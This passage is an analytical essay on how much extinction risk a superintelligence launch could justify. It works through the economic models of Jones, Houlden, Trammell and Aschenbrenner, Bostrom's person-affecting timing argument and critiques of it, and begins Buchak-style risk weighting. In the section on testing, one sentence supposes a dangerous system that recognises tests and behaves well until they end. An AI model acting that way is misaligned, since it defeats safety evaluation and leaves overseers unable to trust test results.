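An expected-utility maximiser can be fanatical only if the value of an outcome can rise without limit. Many utility functions that economists commonly use have an upper bound. Jones (2024) used such functions in *The AI Dilemma* to study how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. He set out the full model in his 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. How much risk is justified depends less on how much growth AI brings than on how quickly extra consumption stops mattering to people.

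### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's model, a planner who wants the best for everyone chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year, the AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and has a probability d of killing everyone. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity's chance of survival is e^(−dT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that any survivors then consume the same amount every year for ever. He also assigns death a utility of 0.

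The planner therefore wants to make e^(−dT) × u(c) as large as possible, where u(c) is the utility of a year lived at consumption c. Suppose she is thinking of running the AI a little longer. Per year, this costs d × u(c), the chance of losing everything times what there is to lose. It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c), the marginal utility. She should continue as long as

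d × u(c) < g × c × u′(c)

or, after dividing both sides by d × c × u′(c),

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/d

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) turns utility into money, and dividing by c turns money into years of consumption. So the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/d years of consumption, and then stop. Population size and the planner's discount rate don't matter, because they multiply the loss and the gain equally.

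Economists estimate the value of a year of life from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Jones uses about that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. An AI that brings 10% growth is therefore worth switching on only if its yearly extinction risk is below a sixth of 10%, about 1.7%.

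Jones tries yearly risks of 1% and 2%, which he describes as "completely made up" and which fall on opposite sides of that threshold. The planner never runs the AI at 2%, but at 1% she runs it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long that takes depends on the shape of the utility function.

### Curvature and the ceiling

The curvature parameter, γ (gamma), measures how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Jones's utility function is

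u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

where log is the natural logarithm. He picks the constant ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today.

With today's consumption set to 1 and γ to 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. A year of life at today's consumption has a utility of 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and no amount of consumption raises it to 7. For γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5. Logarithmic utility, 6 + log c, has no ceiling, since every doubling adds about 0.7 however rich people already are.

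With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption at level c, where c is measured relative to today's consumption. The stopping point is where this value reaches 10, which happens when consumption has risen by 57%. With logarithmic utility, the value is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level.

| γ | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk |
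|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

A planner with logarithmic utility accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction in return for a gain about as large as the present gap between the United States and the poorest countries. But she would not use AI at all if the yearly risk of extinction were 2%. Her decision is therefore a guess, because no one can estimate that risk to within a percentage point.

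A safer AI can lead her to take more risk in total, because she runs it for longer to get more growth. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, she would run it for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction. As the yearly risk approaches zero, her total risk approaches 63%. The same formulas imply that a planner with γ = 2 never accepts a total risk above about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate or yearly risk. This stability seems a better reason to favor the ceiling than any one number in the table.

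In this model, rich and poor people should also disagree about how much AI risk to accept. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of her own consumption, and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes double the average would accept less than 0.8%. By this reasoning, the billionaires who run AI laboratories should be among the most cautious people. If they keep developing AI, they must think the risk is very low, care about something besides consumption, or have an unusually low γ.

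### A single gamble

Launching superintelligence is more like taking one large gamble than running a machine that can be switched off, so Jones's second model fits it better. The planner decides once whether to launch. If they do, there is some probability that everyone dies immediately, and otherwise growth is permanently faster. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. After allowing for births, deaths and impatience, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year.

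For γ = 2, the future without AI is worth

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

The 350 is what the future would be worth if everyone lived at the ceiling from now on. The 25 is the shortfall from people being poorer than that, which is small because ordinary growth gradually removes it. If AI delivers infinite consumption at once, which Jones calls a singularity, the shortfall disappears and the future is worth 350. The gamble is then worthwhile if the chance of survival times 350 is more than 325, the value under ordinary growth, so the risk of extinction must be below 7.1%. At 10% growth, the future is worth about 342 and the cut-off is 4.9%.

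| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption justifies only about two percentage points of extra risk. When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, which is fanaticism again. Jones calls this "unappealing" and notes that a large economic literature uses values of γ above 1.

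The most direct formal reason to want a ceiling is Kosonen's point that the standard axioms of expected utility imply one. The online essay *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* summarises a related proof, by the philosopher Vann McGee, that a person whose utility has no ceiling will accept a series of bets that each look good to her but together guarantee a loss. The series has to be infinite, so no government need fear it in practice, but the result suggests that something is wrong with her preferences.

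But these arguments don't settle how high the ceiling should be. In the worked choice, someone who values utopia at a million has bounded utility but would still launch at a 99.999% risk of extinction if the alternative were Never. Jones's caution comes from setting the ceiling only a sixth above the present, which is a claim about people rather than a requirement of logic. A low ceiling also makes the planner timid, in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, at stakes that governments face.

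### Why longer lives escape the ceiling

The cut-offs rise sharply when AI also halves the death rate. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and the future is worth 7/0.015, or about 467. The planner will then accept an extinction risk of up to 30.4%. The ceiling on utility applies to each year separately, so additional years of life still add value. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction as "in the same units" because both change how many years people live.

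Some of this jump comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. He therefore gives a second example, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan. Without discounting, a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. The effect therefore remains without permanent population growth, although the exact cut-off changes.

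Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the extinction risk a planner will accept, depending on what she expects AI to do for medicine. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the cut-off falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only infinite consumption, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises to 91%, because lower mortality brings the discount rate almost to zero and makes the future with AI worth about eleven times as much as the one without.

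If γ is 2 or more, forecasts of 10%, 30% or infinite growth hardly change how much risk is acceptable, but a believable forecast of much longer lives changes it greatly. The case for accepting a large risk then depends on AI delivering cures, and there is still little evidence that it will.

### The worked choice with a low ceiling

So far the worked choice has valued utopia at 10. Suppose instead that it is worth only 1.2, because richer people gain little from being richer still. The expected utilities become:

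- Launch: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.96
- Delay: 0.627 × 1 + 0.3135 × 1.2 ≈ 1.003
- Never: 1

Delay still ranks first, but only narrowly, and Launch is now the worst option. Under the earlier formula, the highest acceptable risk at u = 1.2 is 0.2/3.2, or 6.25%. Delay's total risk of 5.95% is slightly below this limit, and Launch's 10% is well above it.

Jones's own ceiling is a little lower. With γ = 2, a year at the ceiling is worth 7, compared with 6 today, a ratio of about 1.17. Delay then scores 0.993, so Never is the best option. If utopia also doubled lifespans, and the planner didn't discount the extra years, the ratio could be as high as 2.33. Launch would then score 1.3 and Delay 1.36, and giving up superintelligence would again look like a mistake. Launch scores lower than Delay in every version.

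### What people's savings reveal about γ

Economists estimate γ from ordinary financial behaviour, such as how households move spending between years when returns change. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates, they found a mean of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Both groups of studies use respectable methods, but the difference between their results matters because the ceiling on utility disappears at γ = 1. Jones's cut-off for infinite consumption is over 90% when γ is near 1 and under 3% when γ is 3.

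More data of this kind may not help. Households choose between slightly more and slightly less consumption, but whether utility has a ceiling depends on what happens when consumption is thousands of times higher. A person's γ could be 2 until she is ten times richer than anyone alive, and 1 after that. Her utility would have no ceiling, but nobody could tell that from her savings.

New inventions may also raise the ceiling. In an EA Forum post on *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's objection that a person with unlimited wealth today can live better than one with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because there are new medicines, foods and machines to buy. AI's inventions might raise the ceiling in the same way. If they doubled Jones's ceiling from 7 to 14, the cut-off for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would rise from 7% to 54%.

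Even with γ fixed, results depend on how much the model assumes people value being alive. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar utility function but get far more cautious results. With a discount rate of 3% and AI growth of 30%, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5. (Their text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, apparently a misprint of the 0.0028 in their table.) If γ is 2, the limit is about one in 87,000.

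Curvature explains only part of this. Their numbers are consistent with people initially consuming about 47,000 times the amount that makes life barely worth living. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth roughly 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones estimates six from American data. Changing only this figure to six raises the acceptable risk to about 16%. Their near-zero limits are therefore weak support for banning AI, although the limits would be right if people valued a year of life at 430 years of consumption.

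Growiec and Prettner urge caution about using one parameter, γ, both to describe how people spread consumption over time and to determine how much extinction risk humanity will bear, as these models do. Someone can care strongly about a steady income without having a settled view on extinction risk. The discount rate can matter just as much as γ. With γ = 1, their planner would accept certain extinction 42 years after AI takes over in return for 30% growth until then.

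### One person's ceiling and many people's lives

Jones caps each person's utility per year but adds up people and years, so the total has no ceiling. If AI made the population grow 1.5 percentage points faster, say through more births, the cut-off for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would rise from 7% to 77%. Houlden notes that population growth cancels risk in the first model, so if the AI adds 1% more people each year and carries a 1% yearly risk, the planner never has a reason to stop. He also recalls the notorious result that a planner who adds up welfare should always accept another toss of a coin that either slightly more than doubles the world's welfare or causes extinction, although the chance of surviving ten tosses is below one in a thousand.

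A planner could put the ceiling on the total instead, so that each additional happy life counts for less when there are already many. This stops the coin tossing, but Kosonen proves that a planner who combines such a ceiling with the view that the world is better when total well-being is higher sometimes favours an option that is better for no one and worse for some.

Suppose, for example, that a thousand people can either have 10 units of well-being each for certain or face a single coin toss that gives everyone 22 units on heads and 0 on tails. The toss gives each person 11 units on average, so if these units measure what is good for someone facing risk, everyone is better off with the toss. But suppose the planner uses a scale with a ceiling of 1, on which a total of 0 units counts as 0, 10,000 as 0.9, and 22,000 as 0.99. The certain option then scores 0.9 and the toss 0.495, so she picks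 the certain option against everyone's interests.

Some people will think she is right to be cautious, because a single toss decides everyone's fate. But if the shared risk is her reason for caution, it would be clearer to say so than to pretend that the thousandth happy life is worth less than the first.

Kosonen describes a further problem for theories that also put a floor on utility, as standard expected utility theory requires. A coin toss leads to a very large number of miserable lives if it lands heads, and to one person getting a lollipop if it lands tails. Under these theories, the gamble can count as better if heads brings far more miserable lives and tails brings two lollipops, because more misery barely lowers utility that is already near the floor. A rule for superintelligence needs to handle futures worse than extinction, and with such a floor it would give almost no weight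 to how many people suffered in them.

So both ceilings have problems. A ceiling on each person's utility leaves the planner fanatical about population, and a ceiling on the whole world's utility can lead her to override everyone's interests. For a launch decision, the first seems easier to defend if the planner counts mainly people who will exist either way. The benefits then come from better and longer lives, and she doesn't need to assign a value to trillions of extra people.

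### Waiting and growing

Jones acknowledges that his models leave out safety research and offer no option to wait. Houlden adds both, along with ordinary growth of 2% a year when the AI is off. With near-logarithmic utility, 10% growth with the AI on and a 1% yearly risk, adding ordinary growth alone means the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, which lowers the total risk from about 31% to 14%. The planner gives up less by switching the AI off because the economy keeps growing anyway.

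Houlden then considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, for an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause helped only if γ was low and either the planner discounted little or the pause achieved the larger cut. At best it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. In other cases the pause lowered that value, because people had to wait for the benefits. The pause does more for a planner with low γ, even though low γ is supposed to go with recklessness, because she intends to run the AI for decades and so gains more from a lower yearly risk.

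He also calculated the ideal length of a pause, assuming that each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. In his original table, the ideal pause was 5 or 13 years in some cases and zero in many others. In August 2025 he reported that his code had found local rather than global optima, and that after correction it showed pauses to be worthwhile in cases the table had missed. The original results are therefore poor evidence against pausing. Houlden also warns that a pause without investment in safety would probably achieve little. Progress is slower in the worked choice, where the launch risk halves in ten years, a fall of about 7% a year.

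Waiting has another drawback if the present is already dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can lower the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, as nuclear weapons might. If this stage takes a century, the total risk is 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage takes 50 years and the total risk is 4.9%. If humanity stays at that stage for good, the total risk reaches 63% after a thousand years and keeps rising.

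Their second argument depends on the curvature of utility. Richer people gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In the model, risk first rises as dangerous technologies arrive, then falls as a wealthy society restrains them. Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1. Otherwise extra consumption remains so valuable that the yearly risk never falls fast enough to prevent an eventual catastrophe. The ceiling on utility that leads Jones's planner to refuse a gamble also leads this society to invest in safety.

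The effect is modest. In a simulation with γ = 1.5 and a current risk of about 0.1% a year, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises this by about 0.7 percentage points. The calculation assumes that all technologies advance together and that governments respond with the best possible policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse the result, and say the result is no reason to oppose regulating risky technologies.

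They also distinguish the danger of living with a technology from the danger of introducing it. Jones's models contain the second kind of danger. Each advance carries a fixed risk no matter how soon it comes, so speed doesn't change the total risk. The chance that a launch kills everyone at once is also a danger of introduction. If safety work can make the launch less dangerous, hurrying raises that part of the risk.

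The argument therefore weakens the case for Never more than the case for Delay. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* criticises earlier models for treating stagnation as completely safe, and Never makes the same assumption. Delay already includes a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years, which matches the simulation's 0.1% a year. Launch would offer better odds of survival than Delay only if the risk from waiting exceeded about 5.3% over the decade, or 0.54% a year. Someone who wants to launch now to escape other dangers has to show either that the present is more than five times as dangerous as the example assumes, or that ten years of safety work would achieve much less than it assumes.

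## Longer lives against extinction: Nick Bostrom's argument for accepting high risk

In Jones's model, longer lives justified far more extinction risk than extra wealth did. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his argument for accepting high risk on longer lives. He points out that people who refuse superintelligence will still die, as about 170,000 do every day, so he rejects the common comparison between launching it and playing Russian roulette, where anyone who refuses to play is unharmed. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has only months to live without an operation. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds she could have many healthy years.

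Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. From an impersonal perspective, people who might be born later count too, so extinction is a much greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. He leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, though he found in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can be worthwhile from that perspective if they lower existential risk.

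### Forty years or 1,400

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would bring medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Average life expectancy would then be roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone at once, launching gives people more expected years than never launching when

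(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The cut-off rises to 98.6% if life after the launch is also twice as good, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good. But if the new medicine adds only 20 years, the cut-off is 33%. The argument therefore depends on a treatment for ageing itself, and cures for particular diseases would not be enough.

The argument can justify a high risk even if the treatment isn't certain. In the worked choice, one surviving world in three reaches utopia. If only those worlds get 1,400-year lives and the others keep 40-year ones, the cut-off for acceptable extinction risk is still 92%. Who gets the treatment matters more. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it, average life expectancy would hardly change. Almost no extinction risk would then be worth taking for everyone else.

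### Waiting for better odds

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's next model lets safety work cut the extinction risk by a fixed fraction each year, while people keep dying at a rate of 1 in 40 a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years. His formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting as long as

r × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p)

Here p is the current extinction risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The product r × p is how much a year of waiting lowers the extinction risk. The term m₁ is also the value of the year itself, as a fraction of the 1,400-year life expectancy after a successful launch. The right side is the share of people who die during that year but would have survived an immediate launch.

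Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. If the risk starts at 20%, waiting a year improves the odds by about two percentage points, but the loss from delay is equivalent to about two points, so the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the gain is about five points and the loss is just over one, so the best delay is 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 5%, the best choice is to launch immediately.

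Under Bostrom's argument, an early launch is best when safety work progresses either very slowly or very quickly. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 1% a year, people should launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. If safety work cuts it by 99% a year, they should wait just under a year, because most of the work is done by then.

Bostrom then adds three features. The first is a 3% yearly discount rate, which makes years in the distant future count for less. He next assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. Finally, he lets each extra year of life add less value than the one before. With safety work cutting the risk by 10% a year, the best delays are:

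| Features included | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress alone | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Plus discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Plus better lives | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Plus diminishing value of years | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delays because it reduces the value of living for centuries. But it can shorten them if life after the launch is much better, since impatient people want that life sooner. Discounting also affects the original choice between launching now and never launching. Putting a 3% discount rate into Bostrom's formula lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 97% to about 44%, a figure he doesn't report but which fits his tables.

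Making that life thousands of times better changes little more, because people still have to survive both until the launch and through it. Waiting makes the launch safer but leaves more time for people to die before it. With these discount and progress rates, launching immediately is never the best choice at a risk above about 34%, however good life afterward would be.

The delays are short, and the remaining risks are high. In the last row of the table, people who start with a 50% or 80% risk launch when the risk has fallen to about 21%. They accept that chance of extinction because, under these assumptions, more of them would die if they waited for better odds.

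### Fast development and a short pause

Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest once a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. The risk nearly halves in the first 16 months, then falls by less than a quarter over the next five years. If such a system existed today with a 20% extinction risk, the best pause would be 16 months. At a 5% risk, it would be three and a half months.

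Because of this pattern, Bostrom favors hurrying until the system is built. Suppose the system is ten years away and safety work cuts the 20% risk by 5% a year in the meantime. If developers could speed up as much as they liked, the best plan would be to build the system at once, pause for 16 months and then launch. Bostrom's slogan for this plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 10.5%, compared with about 8.3% if development went at the normal pace and was followed by the best pause, but the slower route would delay the launch by nine years.

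Bostrom's scenarios assume that the burst is as large after a rush as after ten years of preparation. But researchers might need those years to develop the tests and theories that make the burst possible. Nobody has measured the rates either, so the calculation shows only what follows if progress comes mostly at the end.

Tests can improve on a fixed launch date. Bostrom models a decision maker who doesn't know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. She runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing equals the current risk. A terrible system fails repeatedly, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In a scenario where the system is five years away, testing raises the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the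 average launch forward by two years at slightly higher risk, because she no longer waits so long to deploy a system that keeps passing. The benefit would shrink if a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, and it also depends on whether the people in charge would stop after a failure.

Jack Clark, in *Import AI 445*, says critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife, where closing the hand too early causes injury and closing it too late misses the knife. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months. That might be enough for the first part of the burst, which cuts the risk by about 30%, but not for the full 16 months unless rivals stop too.

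A badly run pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, it may achieve little and make people unwilling to pause again when a pause would help more. A ban that exempts national security could move development into the military, with less openness and more interest in weapons. If only some countries stop, the least cooperative ones continue development. Better chips and algorithms may accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ends. A temporary halt might also become permanent, which Bostrom considers a particular danger of a worldwide treaty.

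One commenter objected that most of these are ways for a pause to fail, and so count against a weak pause but not an effective one. That is true, but a government can choose only among the pauses it can bring about. It would need to know how likely each failure is, and Bostrom gives no probabilities. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### The value of the thousandth year

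Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them immediately on tails. To allow for this, he gives x years of life the utility

x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Bostrom's γ measures how quickly extra years of life lose value, while Jones's measured how quickly extra consumption loses value within a year, so the two numbers aren't comparable. Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical figure from health economics, with a range of 0.15 to 0.35.

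With this utility function, the cut-off for the basic choice between 40 years and 1,400 is 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ). The table below shows the results of this calculation, which Bostrom doesn't make. The last column gives the highest risk of dying today that a person with the same γ would accept to double her remaining life.

| γ | Highest acceptable extinction risk | Highest acceptable risk for a doubled life |
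|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 50% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 7% |

Within the range that Bostrom uses, curvature barely affects the result, since even a γ of 0.35 gives a cut-off of 90%. But a person with a γ of 0.26 would accept a 40% chance of dying today to double their remaining years, and many people would surely refuse. Someone who would accept at most a 7% chance of dying for the same gain has a γ of about 0.9. That person shouldn't accept more than a 30% extinction risk even for 1,400 years, though this limit is still three times the risk of Launch in the worked choice.

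The estimates from health economics concern lifespans that people can imagine, so they provide little evidence about how the thousandth year compares with the fiftieth. The formula is unrealistic at a γ of 1 or more because it makes immediate death infinitely bad. No benefit could then justify any chance of it, but in practice everyone accepts some risk of death.

Another view is that a life of about 70 years is complete and further years add little. If so, the benefits that could justify the risk of superintelligence would mainly be improvements to life within an ordinary lifespan. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it today, which the new medicine might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for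 excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives even in poor conditions, but it can't show how much anyone would value a life of many centuries.

### Launch and Delay for people now alive

When only humanity's survival counted, Delay was better than Launch because it lowered the total risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5.95%. Bostrom's perspective reverses this. At a yearly death rate of 1 in 40, about 22% of people now alive would die during the ten-year wait. If every successful launch brings 1,400-year lives, the expected years per person are:

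- Launch: 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260
- Delay: about 9 years during the wait, plus 0.78 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 1,400, or about 1,030 in total
- Never: 40

Even if ten years of work removed all the risk from the launch, Delay would give only about 1,090 years. If the work halved the risk, as in the worked example, Delay would give more years than Launch only if the initial risk were above about 36%. Fewer people would die during a shorter delay, but at this rate of safety progress, launching immediately is still better under Bostrom's formula at any risk below about 26%.

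However, the yearly death rate of 1 in 40 (2.5%) is much too high for the next ten years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of eight billion people. He gets 2.5% by assuming that everyone faces the same yearly risk for life, but most people die when they are old. If 8% of people now alive die over the decade instead of 22%, Delay gives about 1,220 years. Launch is still better, but by about 40 years instead of 230.

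The average also hides a conflict between young and old people. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, so Delay gives her about 1,320 expected years, more than Launch. Someone with a 50% chance of dying in that time would get only about 670 from Delay. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch. He argues that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best launch date moves earlier still.

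The case for waiting therefore depends partly on ordinary medicine. If doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die while waiting, and Bostrom's tables give longer pauses when death rates fall beforehand. Commenters complained that he treats this as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it has been slow so far. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to place any pause as late as possible.

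### Future generations and other people's lives

Many readers objected that the paper leaves out future generations. One wrote that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Another case in the discussion is a world where everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily to the end. If only the welfare of people now alive counts, this is no catastrophe, yet almost any politician would call it one. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström admires some things about Bostrom but reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, which he considers "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

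Bostrom answers that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other views, and that working out what each implies is useful. He adds that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. This is a fair description of most budgets, but a government can give future people less than equal weight and still give them some. Critics also noted that the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people don't count.

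A more general objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. Suppose a couple can have one child now, whose life will be barely good, or a different child later, whose life will be wonderful. Having the first child harms nobody, since that child would not otherwise exist, so a simple person-affecting view permits it. A launch date also affects which people are born, and a simple view would ignore how well their lives go. According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, philosophers long considered this the most serious objection, but a growing number accept that having the first child is permissible, and others have built versions of the view that avoid that conclusion.

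Even people who care only about those now alive can object to counting only years of life. The researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that people with young grandchildren may prefer to wait while people with ageing parents may prefer to hurry, and he expects these preferences to roughly cancel. That may be true of family ties, but no opposing wish offsets the wish for humanity to continue.

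Giving that wish a little weight could lead someone who accepts most of Bostrom's assumptions to favour a delay of a decade. One commenter recalculated his model with a 20% initial risk and safety work that cuts it by 10% a year. The best launch date for people now alive is then in eight months, which gives them about 1,120 expected years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for future generations, they could wait 11 years, which would lower the extinction risk from 19% to about 6%.

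The same commenter worried that the launch would never come, because the people alive each year would always choose to wait a few more years. This doesn't happen in Bostrom's basic timing model, because the risk falls each year and so the best remaining wait shortens by exactly a year. But he thinks real decision makers could keep postponing, for instance if healthy, middle-aged people were always in charge and each group preferred to leave the gamble to the next.

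### One shared risk or billions of separate ones

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. The commenter who recalculated his model used this to compare two launches. One has a 97% chance of killing everyone. The other is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. The basic model rates them as equally good, because both give an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have without a launch. Most people would regard the second launch as mass murder. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first one worse, because it would probably end humanity, while the second would leave 240 million survivors who could have descendants.

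Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He also gave two reasons why the deals might differ in the other direction. Killing people may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. And choosing the victims by lottery gives everyone an equal chance but very unequal results, which matters to some egalitarians. These reasons explain part of the horror at the second deal, but they don't make a 97% risk of extinction seem acceptable.

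There are good reasons to give extra weight to a risk that everyone shares. When people die separately, even in large numbers, survivors can look after the orphans, finish what the dead began and learn from what went wrong, but extinction leaves nobody to do this. People also care about things that outlast them, such as their families, languages and discoveries, and extinction would destroy all of these.

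The case against giving extinction extra weight is that each person faces her own risk of death, whatever happens to others. Suppose one policy carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, and another gives each of eight billion people a separate 11% chance of dying. A planner who chooses the second to avoid extinction raises everyone's risk of death and causes 80 million more deaths on average. If only the welfare of people now alive matters, it is hard to justify this choice to them. The planner seems to need to value something beyond their individual survival, such as the lives of later generations or the projects they leave behind.

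Delay is a trade of this kind, because it accepts more separate deaths from age and disease to reduce the shared risk. At Bostrom's death rate, out of every 100 people now alive, 22 die during the wait and a shared catastrophe kills between four and five more on average. Launch kills ten on average, all in a shared catastrophe. If we ignore the few years that people live while waiting, Delay is better when a death in a shared catastrophe counts at least four times as much as a separate one. With the more realistic figure of 8% dying over the decade, a death in a shared catastrophe needs to count only about 1.8 times as much. Someone would give it that weight if she thinks losing all future generations would be at least 80% as bad as losing everyone now alive.

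## A long future that may be miserable: Richard Pettigrew's argument from risk aversion

Jones and Bostrom allow for caution by assuming that each extra unit of consumption or year of life is worth less than the last. But someone could agree that utopia is ten times as good as the present and still give a 30% chance of it less than 30% weight. Risk-weighted expected utility, a rule developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, permits this. It gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, which in most discussions of superintelligence means extinction. Richard Pettigrew, also a philosopher, applied the rule to futures worse than extinction and found that a cautious person might have reason to hasten humanity's end.

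### Weighting outcomes by rank

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) describes a prospective student choosing between law school and music school. She values a successful career in music at 10, a successful career in law at 1 and failure in either at 0. Her chance of success is 99% in law and 10% in music. The expected utility is 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so under the standard rule she should choose music school. Buchak thinks the student could reasonably choose law, since she has only one life and would probably fail as a musician.

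To apply Buchak's rule, rank the possible outcomes from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst, then add each improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

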